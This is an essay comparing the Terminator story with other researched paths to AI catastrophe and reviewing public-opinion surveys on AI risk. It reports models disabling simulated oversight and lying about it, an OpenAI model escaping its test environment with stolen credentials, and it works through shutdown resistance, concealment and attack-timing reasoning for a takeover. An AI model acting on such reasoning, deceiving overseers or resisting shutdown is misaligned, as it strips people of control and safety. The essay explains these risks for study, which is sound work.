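# The Terminator scenario compared with other paths for advanced AI

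## What counts as a catastrophe and what the paths are

The Terminator scenario comes from the *Terminator* films, in which a military AI called Skynet suddenly turns on humanity, first with nuclear weapons and then with robots that hunt the survivors. It is the public's best-known picture of how AI could end in disaster. Researchers who study the risk have described several other paths, and in some of them no AI turns on people. Is anything like the films' story the most plausible path to an AI catastrophe, and which other paths deserve comparable attention?

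The most likely path may not deserve the highest priority. Priority also depends on how bad and how lasting the outcome would be, how many people already work to prevent it, and how much additional work would help. Suppose one path has a 10% chance of happening and nobody knows how to lower it, while another has a 2% chance that a research programme could halve. Work on the second path would reduce risk more, by one percentage point, even though that path is less likely.

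Philosophers in the field often separate the question of how likely an AI catastrophe is from the question of whether it deserves attention. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, but still studies AI takeover, partly because understanding the risk better would help people reduce it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is unsure how much weight the argument for catastrophe deserves, but remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out, though, that speculative future threats compete for attention with poverty, global health and climate change.

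### Extinction, collapse and loss of control

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts such catastrophes by what becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form".

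An engineered virus that killed every human being would cause extinction. A nuclear war and a long winter would cause a collapse if they destroyed industry and farming everywhere and the scattered survivors never rebuilt. *Existential catastrophe*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, requires the collapse to be global, so one ruined continent would not qualify. Humanity would be permanently disempowered if eight billion people went on living, perhaps in comfort, while AI systems made every decision that shapes society and no vote, strike or revolt could ever change that.

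Comfortable disempowerment is hard to classify. Bales distinguishes three possible meanings of "human disempowerment". Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Under incapacitation, people lose the ability to find food and shelter and to build good lives. Under disenfranchisement, humans lose their influence over the direction of civilisation. The eight billion people in the example are disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Their situation counts as a catastrophe under the definition above, because the loss of control is permanent and humanity could not correct its AI guardian if it turned out to be less benevolent than it seemed. Someone content to live under such a guardian might still not call it a catastrophe.

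Philosophers still disagree about how to define an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks, among other things, whether the term should describe how the future turns out or how much an event damages humanity's prospects at the time. A war that nearly ended civilisation but was followed by a lucky recovery could count as a catastrophe under the second definition but not the first. A catastrophe need not be sudden, and *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* applies the term to slow-moving disasters too.

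The popular shorthand "p(doom)", a person's best guess at the probability that AI ends in doom, obscures these distinctions. In September 2026 Axios noted, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. A forecaster who gives extinction a 5% chance, and permanent AI rule over a living humanity a further 40%, can honestly report a p(doom) of either 5% or 45%. The figures alone therefore don't show whether a colleague who reports 20% is more or less worried than that forecaster.

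Some people do use "doom" in the narrow sense. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. A self-selected sample of that size cannot show how common this usage is, but it is enough to make an estimate of p(doom) hard to interpret unless its author says which outcomes it covers. *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an outcome many people would not call doom can still be an existential catastrophe by the standard definition. A low p(doom) is therefore compatible with a high estimate of existential risk.

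### Misaligned AI and superintelligence

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, describes two ways this can come about. Developers may set a goal that poorly represents what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A system may also learn the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

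A misaligned AI need not be malicious or conscious, and many misalignments would be trivial. Thorstad's example is an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. To endanger humanity, an AI would need goals that were much more badly wrong. It would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or so much weight to something else that it would disempower everyone to achieve it. AI systems will plausibly be misaligned to some degree, but that doesn't show they will be misaligned this severely.

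The definition also makes alignment depend on the makers' intentions, so an AI that faithfully helps its maker overthrow a government counts as aligned, however terrible the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows a wider usage, in which the relevant intentions can also be those of users, particular communities or society as a whole. Judged by society's intentions, the same AI would be misaligned. The narrower usage has the advantage of distinguishing dangers caused by an AI's goals from dangers caused by the people who control it.

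Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, according to an Asia Times article by a signatory of the October 2025 call to halt superintelligence research. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind set a higher bar in *From AGI to ASI*, comparing superintelligence with large organisations of people rather than with individuals. The difference matters for any takeover scenario, because an AI that can outthink any individual general may still be unable to defeat an army with its engineers, spies and supply officers. Genewein and colleagues add that even an AI far beyond human level would not be omnipotent, and would not necessarily be able to reshape matter at will with tiny robots.

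The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds, roughly, that an agent's intelligence does not determine its final goals, so a highly intelligent system need not be benevolent or hostile.

### Why a harmless goal can give a reason to seek power

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals share the same useful subgoals, such as survival and acquiring resources. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, illustrates it with an AI whose job is to clean a factory. If somebody switches the AI off, the floor will get dirty, so staying on serves its goal. Extra detergent, electricity and money would make a clean floor more certain, so acquiring resources serves the goal too. If somebody reprogrammed the AI to sort parcels, it would stop cleaning, so keeping its current goal is also useful. An AI whose goal was to make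 a cup of coffee or prove a theorem would have much the same subgoals. Tarsney suggests that most of these subgoals are forms of power, meaning the ability to achieve one's goals.

The cleaning machine therefore has a reason to seek power, but this does not show that it will act on that reason. Thorstad argues that Bostrom's well-known statement of the thesis conflates the claim that certain things would help with almost any goal with the claim that intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The degree of power-seeking matters too. A machine that orders too much detergent has acquired resources, but that is not a takeover. The argument for catastrophe depends on agents that would pursue power to the point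 of permanently disempowering humanity.

Tarsney uses a mathematical model to study how much the thesis can predict about an agent whose goals are unknown. The agent has a utility for every possible outcome, a number that measures how good that outcome is for it, and always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The utilities are random, with no bias towards any outcome. An agent has more power in this model when it can bring about a larger set of outcomes or of gambles between them. Tarsney tries four precise definitions of "larger" and proves that, on three of them, an agent with random utilities is more likely to choose the more powerful position than the less powerful one.

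But in many positions, no ranking of the options by power would predict which one the agent chooses. Tarsney's proof uses a pair of options, illustrated here with four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any single outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving each of the rest at 1/6.

| What the agent values | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of boosting one |
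|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please will want protection against the one bad result, while one that is hard to please will want a better chance at the one good result, so nobody can predict which option an agent will take without knowing something about its goals. The choice is easier to predict when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because that power would help it achieve nearly any goal. We can predict much less from the thesis in a world of many strong rivals, where a bid for power is dangerous and takes a lot of resources.

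Developers do not choose an AI's goals at random, and Tarsney does not assume that they do. Thorstad raises this as a separate objection. He says most ways of rearranging his own values would have him robbing old ladies instead of helping them across the road, but his upbringing made such values unlikely, and he expects training to do something similar for capable AI. He also reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model may not act as it says it would. In laboratory tests described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. These tests are also inconclusive, because the instruction encouraged ruthless behaviour.

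### The seven cases

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive path, which reaches catastrophe through one overwhelming event, from an accumulative path, which reaches it through many smaller harms that add up.

Axios sorts experts' fears into two groups, people weaponising AI and people losing control of it. Seven cases give a finer division:

1. The Terminator scenario: a military AI turns on humanity at once, with nuclear weapons and then robots.
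2. Sudden takeover: misaligned AI systems seize decisive power over society within a short time, by force, deception or both.
3. Gradual disempowerment: people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any AI plotting it.
4. AI-enabled human takeover: a person or small group uses AI that obeys them to seize or entrench power.
5. War and deliberate mass harm: AI helps to start or worsen a war, or helps attackers to kill on a vast scale.
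6. An AI that leaves or ignores humanity: a powerful AI pursues its goals away from Earth, or on Earth without interfering with people.
7. An AI that trades: a powerful AI gains more from exchange with people than from taking what they have.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues developed much of the current idea of gradual disempowerment. In an abstract reproduced in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, they argue that even incremental progress in AI poses a substantial risk, without any coordinated bid for power. Many of the darker stories assume that a powerful AI with the wrong goals would have reason to destroy or dispossess people. The cases in which an AI leaves or trades test that assumption. Thompson, an economist, argues that power and misalignment together are not enough to give an AI such a reason.

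The cases overlap, so their probabilities cannot simply be added. The film's story is one kind of sudden takeover, and a clique that used AI to seize a state might later lose control of the AI.

The same questions apply to each case, starting with what has to happen and in what order. Each additional step a scenario requires makes it less likely. As Thorstad sets it out, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe from power-seeking AI has six steps: powerful AI agents become feasible, people have strong incentives to build them, aligned ones prove much harder to build than misaligned ones, some of the misaligned ones seek power, the problem grows until humanity has lost control, and the loss amounts to a catastrophe. If each step had an 80% chance given the steps before it, the chance of all six would be about 26%.

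The paths differ in whether the AI must be misaligned and whether people must intend harm, and these differences affect what would help. Better alignment would not stop a general from using an obedient AI to help him seize the capital, and it might make the AI more useful to him. Gradual disempowerment requires neither misaligned AI nor ill will. Some cases are mixed. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a person could direct an AI to undermine human control.

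The evidence ranges from real incidents and laboratory experiments to formal models and thought experiments. An experiment can show that an AI system can deceive an overseer, but showing that such a system could hold power against armies and governments takes much more evidence.

Finally, the paths differ in how much warning they give and whether society could recover. An engineered pandemic might come with a few weeks' warning, and a society with enough survivors could recover from it. A country that had handed its economy and administration to AI over several decades would have had years of warning but might still be unable to take them back.

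## The Terminator story, claim by claim

In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier, Kyle Reese, arrives in Los Angeles from the year 2029 to protect a waitress, Sarah Connor. He tells her that the military will build Skynet, a network of defence computers "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". Skynet will become intelligent and see every human being as a threat, including the people on its own side. It will decide humanity's fate "in a microsecond" and start a nuclear war. Machines will then herd the survivors into extermination camps, until a resistance led by Sarah's future son John breaks Skynet's defences. Close to defeat, Skynet sends a humanoid robot, the Terminator, back to 1984 to kill Sarah before she can have John.

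*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) gives a different account of how the war starts. Bombers already fly without crews when Skynet takes over strategic defence on 4 August 1997. It learns at a "geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet responds by firing its missiles at Russia, expecting the counterattack to kill its enemies at home, and three billion people die.

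In Reese's version, Skynet attacks people who, as far as he knows, have done nothing to it, so an engineer who wanted to prevent the war would have to change what the system treats as a threat. In the later version, Skynet attacks people who are about to shut it down, so the engineer would need a system that lets people switch it off.

The story contains six claims that can be judged separately: Skynet becomes conscious, it hates or fears people, it controls nuclear weapons, it fights with humanoid robots, it attacks before it can win, and people can beat it. Researchers who fear an AI takeover drop some of these claims and change others a lot.

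### Consciousness

Most of these researchers' arguments don't require AI to be conscious. An article from the Future of Life Institute (2015), which works on the risks of powerful technology, warns that an AI without human common sense could endanger people "with no malevolence or even consciousness required". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted elsewhere by the institute, says the danger comes from a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, not from "spooky emergent consciousness". A chess program can take its opponent's queen without feeling anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, guess in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?* that superintelligence will not be conscious, but add that their argument doesn't depend on this guess. They compare consciousness to blood, which a human arm needs but a robotic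 arm doesn't.

"Self-aware" also has a weaker meaning that does matter for safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes situational awareness, the ability of a system to report facts about itself, recognise when people are monitoring it and adjust its behaviour. Skynet needs this ability because it could not act to stop its operators from cutting the power if it did not know they were about to, but it could recognise the danger without feeling panic.

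*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues instead that consciousness would make a difference. An AI with good grounds for believing it was not conscious might see no reason why its own shutdown should matter. An AI that believed it was conscious might conclude, on utilitarian grounds, that its welfare outweighed everyone else's and that killing humanity was morally right. This is a reasonable point about selfish motives, but the factory-cleaning AI's reason to stay on is to clean the floor, and it would still have that reason if it were proven to feel nothing. The paper grants that alignment problems would remain.

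### Hatred, fear and the drive to survive

People who reject the comparison often object that real AI would not hate us. The journalist Kelsey Piper, asked about *Terminator 2* on a podcast in March 2021, called it ridiculous to imagine robots that develop "a deep loathing for humanity". The pseudonymous blogger skluug answered in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (2022) that the films contain no such hatred. Skynet sees people as a threat or defends itself against them, and the Terminator kills without emotion. Critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, whose machine villain calls humanity a plague.

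So the claim that the AI would hate people can be dropped, and few researchers ever defended it. Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that he knew of nobody who worried about malevolent AI. The claim that the AI would fear people can be dropped too, if fear means an emotion. To treat people as a threat, an AI only has to predict that they may interfere with what it is doing.

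In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that an AI would not mind such interference, because intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". Humans confuse intelligence with that drive because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain status and reproduce. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI never went through natural selection, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Even among animals, intelligence and the drive to dominate are only loosely linked. Orangutans are highly intelligent, yet they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance.

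According to the instrumental convergence argument, an AI needs no survival instinct to protect itself, because surviving helps with almost any task. Russell made this argument to both men in an online debate about their article. For example, a robot might be rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the robot any feelings about death or power. If there is a 2% chance that the person will switch it off, and nothing else can go wrong, pressing the button raises the chance of coffee from 98% to 100%.

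Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. Suppose pressing the button gave other people a reason to destroy the robot, and they succeeded 5% of the time before it could finish. Its chance of getting the coffee would fall to 95%, and it would do better to leave the person alone. Zador added that a robot too powerful to fear retaliation could protect itself in many other ways, such as by putting an impenetrable shield around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid. Zador's objection weakens the inference that a robot resisting shutdown would kill people, but the robot would still have a motive to resist.

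LeCun answered instead that engineers would write a rule against harming people into the robot's objective, and correct the objective if the robot still behaved badly. He compared leaving out such a rule to building a car without brakes. Russell argued that Facebook, where LeCun then worked, had stopped maximising clicks on its platform, so its engineers must have given a very powerful system the wrong objective in the first place. LeCun found the same episode reassuring because the company had noticed the bad effects and made a correction.

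They disagree about whether people will always get the chance to make the correction. Software that ranks posts cannot stop its engineers from changing what it ranks for, but a system that understood what its engineers were about to do and had the means to prevent it might stop them, as Skynet does when its operators try to correct their mistake by shutting it down.

### The missiles and the robots

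There is little doubt that a computer could fire a missile, as the journalist Matt Yglesias remarks in *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022). But Skynet gets its chance because the government removes people from strategic defence before the machine has done anything wrong. A law keeping humans in nuclear decisions, which Hunt calls for in *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?*, would close off that route.

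A takeover also need not involve nuclear weapons, which are a poor choice for an AI. A nuclear war would wreck the power stations and factories that keep its computers running, and kill the workers who maintain them. In the story, Skynet deals with this by forcing survivors to work for it.

Fewer people defend the story's robot army. Butterick, in *Domination*, calls an army of humanoid machines "economically irrational", because an AI at war would have simpler and cheaper weapons available. He calls this mistake the Skynet fallacy. Filmmakers choose whatever looks interesting on screen, so their picture of AI is unlikely to be accurate. The director, James Cameron, similarly admitted that casting Arnold Schwarzenegger as a robot meant to pass unnoticed among people "made no sense whatsoever", since anyone would spot him in a crowd.

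The charge is slightly unfair, because Skynet also uses aircraft and tanks, and a machine with arms and legs suits hunting people through buildings with stairs, locked doors and cellars. But any robot army needs factories first, and Butterick expects an AI to use what already exists. That includes people, who are plentiful and can be manipulated by algorithms, as the internet's business model shows. He finds HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, more believable than Skynet, because HAL cannot move about and has to work through the ship's systems and the astronauts' trust in it.

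### When to attack, and who would win

Skynet starts its war on the day it becomes self-aware, and by 2029 it is losing. A more careful AI would wait, and concealment is a standard part of modern takeover arguments. Butterick expects a dangerous AI to cause no visible trouble for a long time and to keep resistance low by giving people things they like. It would not have to be clever to do this, because systems that caused alarm early would meet resistance early, leaving the ones that didn't. He thinks such a system is likely to be "brutally stupid", more like an advertising network gone wrong than a general, and that it could come to dominate people without intending to.

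In *Terminator 2*, Skynet has a reason to hurry because its operators are trying to shut it down. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of winning a conflict now and would have an 80% chance in five years. Waiting is the better plan if it has more than a one-in-four chance of lasting those five years without anyone stopping it. Once its operators try to shut it down, that chance is close to zero, so attacking now is the better plan. A premature attack is therefore plausible from a system facing shutdown, but hard to explain in Reese's version, where nobody has threatened Skynet yet.

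The films show a roughly fair fight in which the machines never do anything especially clever, skluug notes, presumably because there would be no film if humans had no chance of winning. Against a superintelligence, real events might be "worse than Terminator". One reason, according to MIRI, is that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. MIRI also expects AI that surpasses humans to do so by a wide margin.

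That comparison is about speed of thought, but a war also takes fuel, repairs and territory. LeCun made this point in the debate with Russell, arguing that even a superintelligent machine has to obey physics and that its hardware can be attacked, just as a virus with essentially no intelligence can kill a person. The outcome of a conflict would depend on how far ahead the AI is and what it controls at the start. Researchers who expect the AI to be far ahead reject the films' ending as too hopeful.

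### Does the comparison help?

According to skluug, the films and the research share two premises: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Anyone who denies the resemblance and then describes machines wiping out humanity will sound confused or evasive. A Vox article, for example, had a headline saying that AI disaster would not look like the Terminator. It described a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence, which the journalist took to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that control of the military was a central example of what he meant, and that this part of his scenario was "more like Terminator".

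Yglesias also likes the films for their politics. Sarah Connor tries to prevent the war by destroying the research behind Skynet, but *Terminator 3* shows that she only delayed the war. The American military is competing with Russia and China, so destroying one project will not end the work. He recommends the analogy as a way to start a conversation, as long as the speaker immediately explains that the worry is about Skynet, not androids carrying shotguns.

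That condition is easy to overlook. Butterick begins his essay with an American congressman who defended light regulation by saying that AI's dangers do not include an army of evil robots. The congressman could dismiss the robots without discussing what an AI might do through computers, money or people. An opinion piece for the R Street Institute in September 2026 was headlined *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI*. The libertarian magazine Reason, in contrast, complains in its review of *The Terminator* (2024) that the image of murderous metal machines has made people more frightened of AI than they should be.

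Zador and LeCun think the scenario distracts from likelier harms, such as AI weapons, lost jobs and rising inequality. The comparison does leave these out, along with gradual disempowerment and the possibility that a person seizes power with an obedient AI. skluug later conceded having had only misaligned AI in mind. For misaligned AI, the analogy is a fair introduction to why a machine might turn on its makers, but it gives a poor picture of how the machine would fight them.

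### The conflict over the off switch

Skynet's resistance to being shut down in *Terminator 2* is the most plausible part of the story. People give a capable system an important job, become alarmed by it and try to turn it off, and the system has a reason to stop them. *2001: A Space Odyssey* has the same conflict without an army. HAL turns on the astronauts after they discuss disconnecting it, because it sees their plan as a danger to the mission.

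In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Kellman and Bahr (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, that some people named 22 July "Skynet Day". The model broke through limits that its makers had set, but Kellman and Bahr describe no fight over shutting it down, and they write that the films' Skynet "is not at hand".

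The conflict can arise only if a system recognises that people may switch it off, would do its task better if they didn't, and has some way to prevent them. Preventing them is probably the hardest part, because cutting the power to one computer is easy. A system that had copied itself elsewhere would be much harder to stop. At the end of *Terminator 3*, the heroes look for Skynet's central core and find that there isn't one, because the program is already running on thousands of machines around the world.

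## How far the Terminator story shapes public thinking

Writers on AI often assume that films determine what the public thinks about it. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, which discusses the *Terminator* series, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru says, "Pop culture has this huge power to shape peoples' thinking". *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reviews work by the philosopher Stephen Cave, who writes that stories about intelligent machines can become "entangled" with the real technology.

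The claim that the Terminator story shapes public thinking could mean that people picture a killer robot when they hear "artificial intelligence", that they think a machine uprising is likely, or that they worry about an uprising more than about anything else AI might do. These don't have to go together. A translator might think of Arnold Schwarzenegger whenever AI comes up, consider an uprising very unlikely, and worry mostly about her job. Surveys give some support to the idea that people picture killer robots, but very little to the idea that an uprising is their main worry. Whether people say an uprising is likely depends heavily on how pollsters ask.

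### The picture people have of AI

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, studied what Americans learn about AI from films, television and video games. They held focus groups with students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin and, in spring 2020, surveyed 1,222 people across the United States, with quotas for age, education and gender based on the census.

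Respondents often pictured AI as a robot. When they had to describe AI in one word, 37% gave an answer such as "robot" or "android", and another 11% named some future technology, often a fictional machine such as R2-D2 or HAL 9000. Respondents also chose from a list of images of AI in entertainment. Killer robots were picked by 527 of them (about 43%) and helpful robots by 647 (about 53%), so helpful robots were more familiar than killer ones. *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen* reports similar answers from people in Poland, whose most common examples of AI were a humanoid robot, an advanced computer and a self-driving car.

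Only 35% of the American respondents rated the AI in the *Terminator* films as realistic, while 49% rated it as unrealistic. More of them found *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong, realistic (57%), and the same was true of *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with his digital assistant (54%). In the focus groups, which watched clips from *Terminator 2*, only one participant thought that any kind of doomsday was realistic. The scenario this participant expected was much closer to Butterick's runaway advertising network than to Skynet. A machine that was very clever in one way and extremely stupid in another would burn the world by accident while trying to optimise some product.

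Nader and colleagues also looked for signs that films change beliefs. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. That belief was weakly linked to finding the portrayals realistic. It was held by 24% of the 455 people who thought entertainment depicts AI realistically and 19% of the 175 who thought the depictions unrealistic. They report this difference as statistically significant, but a gap of five percentage points between groups of that size could easily arise by chance. The people who found the portrayals realistic were also more optimistic about the future of AI, which does not fit well with the idea that films have frightened them. Even a strong link would not show that films change beliefs, because someone who already fears AI may find a frightening film more convincing.

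The survey is also old. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and 58% of the American adults YouGov (2025) polled in October 2025 had used a chatbot. People who use chatbots regularly may no longer think of a robot first when they hear about AI.

### How likely people think it is

The same YouGov poll asked 1,770 adults how likely each of five predictions about AI was to come true "at some point in the future". For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% answered "very likely" and 34% "somewhat likely", which YouGov adds up to 53% after rounding. This is the source of the statistic that 53% of Americans expect AI to destroy humanity, which makes the question sound stronger than it was. The prediction had no deadline, so someone thinking of the distant future could agree with it. It also didn't specify how the destruction would happen. Respondents could have had in mind Skynet, a terrorist with an AI-designed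 virus, or no particular cause.

People also tended to call everything on the list likely. About 63% said it was likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, and 61% said it was likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. These predictions are hard to reconcile, yet at least 24% of respondents must have called both likely, since the two figures add up to 124%. The destruction of humanity had the least support of the five predictions, at 53%. Elsewhere in the poll, even fewer people, 47%, expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity. Many respondents were probably expressing general unease rather than a definite forecast.

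Far fewer people choose AI when they have to weigh it against other threats. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 American citizens to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth with 16%, just ahead of a volcano or tsunami.

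AI ranks even lower when people have to name threats without a list to choose from. In the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It then sorted the answers into categories and weighted them to match the British population. Climate change came up in 58% of answers, nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in 42%, pandemics in 37%, cosmic events such as asteroids in 25%, and AI or robots in only 9%.

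| Survey | What people had to do | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, October 2025 | Rate how likely AI is to destroy humanity at some point | 53% |
| YouGov, US, August 2025 | Pick up to three likeliest causes of extinction from a list | 16% |
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | Name three likeliest causes in the next 100 years, with no list | 9% |

These figures are compatible. Someone who thinks AI is somewhat likely to destroy humanity may still leave it out of their top three if they think nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are more likely. But if the Terminator story dominated people's thinking about the end of the world, far more than one in eleven would mention AI or robots when asked how the world might end.

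In a 2023 YouGov poll that listed possible causes of extinction, about 17% of British respondents chose AI, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted. Rethink Priorities offers two possible reasons for the gap. People may not think of extinction by AI until somebody suggests it. Or they may think of it but not say so for fear of looking silly, until seeing it on the list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer. If the second explanation is right, the films may be partly why the answer sounds silly.

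No survey question covered how a nuclear war would begin, so a respondent thinking of Skynet's missiles might have chosen nuclear war as an answer. There are probably few such respondents, but the survey results don't show how many.

An average can also hide wide disagreement about how likely human extinction from AI is. In an earlier survey of Americans by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 15%, while the most common answer was about 1%. Depending on the average used, the typical American can seem to take the danger seriously or to almost dismiss it.

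### What people worry about

Travis M., in *What concerns people about AI?*, reports a study that the organisation Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. It asked 403 people in the United States to rate 16 possible concerns about AI, shown in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The ranking by average concern was:

1. Misinformation, including faked videos
2. Scams and manipulation of individuals
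3. Authoritarian control
4. Loss of jobs
5. Concentration of power
6. Armed autonomous drones
7. Ceding more and more control to AI
8. Ideological bias
9. Plagiarism of human work
10. Bias and discrimination
11. Inequality
12. People secretly using AI
13. Superintelligence
14. Low-quality AI content
15. Relationships with AI
16. Suffering of AI systems

Skynet combines three of these. It is an autonomous weapon, people have handed control to it, and it becomes superintelligent. Drones and the loss of control came sixth and seventh, but superintelligence came only thirteenth, below students passing off AI-written essays as their own. The exact order in the middle of the list means little, because many neighbouring items have overlapping margins of error. But the top three concerns stand clearly above the bottom twelve, so it is safe to conclude that these people worried less about superintelligence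 than about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control.

On average, respondents were also more than "somewhat concerned" (2 on the scale) about superintelligence, as they were about every other item except the suffering of AI systems. People who worried about one item also tended to worry about the others, and a single general level of concern accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. For most people, then, worry about superintelligence seems to be part of a broader worry about AI.

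A much larger survey had similar results. Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents rated how worried they were about each of 20 possible harms. The three most common worries were job loss (64% were at least somewhat worried), cognitive dependency, meaning that people who rely on AI lose the ability to think for themselves (56%), and misinformation (52%). Job loss ranked first in every state and among both Democrats and Republicans.

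Anthropic also reports that people worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than about AI "going rogue". Its summary doesn't include a figure for rogue AI, but the figure must be between a quarter and a half, because every harm on the list worried at least a quarter of respondents and only the top three worried a majority. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in how people see the technology's dangers, though its finding that most Americans fear for their jobs does not flatter the company.

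Job loss came first in this survey but fourth in Clearer Thinking's. One reason may be that Anthropic counted how many people were worried at all, while Clearer Thinking averaged how worried they were. A mild but common fear would rank higher by Anthropic's method. The two lists of fears also differed. For example, Clearer Thinking didn't ask about cognitive dependency.

Expectations of job losses have grown since. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 71% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac University (2026) found a sharper rise, to 70% in March 2026 from 56% less than a year earlier. Fear of extinction has sometimes grown too. A later YouGov poll found more Americans concerned that AI would end the human race than in March 2025, but fewer who expected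 it to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. The two worries don't always rise together, so job loss may not remain the more common one.

In these surveys, the public's worries are closer to the other paths to catastrophe than to the films. Authoritarian control and concentration of power, third and fifth on Clearer Thinking's list, fit the scenario in which people use obedient AI to seize power. Ceding control to AI, in seventh place, resembles gradual disempowerment. Clearer Thinking describes it as software choosing advertisements and videos and making more of society's decisions each year, with no mention of a hostile machine. The rankings don't show which path is the most dangerous, but a person who wants to talk about the less cinematic paths can start from worries that many people already have.

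### Whether doom stories crowd out other worries

Zador and LeCun complained that the Terminator scenario distracts people from more likely harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

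Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing catastrophe, immediate harms and benefits. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up an outcome's likelihood with its severity, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. If doom stories distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate these harms lower than those who read nothing.

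On a five-point scale, the doom headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The best evidence that the headlines distract people from immediate harms came from the second experiment, in which people who had read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. In the third experiment, which was larger, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect.

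In the third experiment, participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe, including those who had just read that AI might end humanity.

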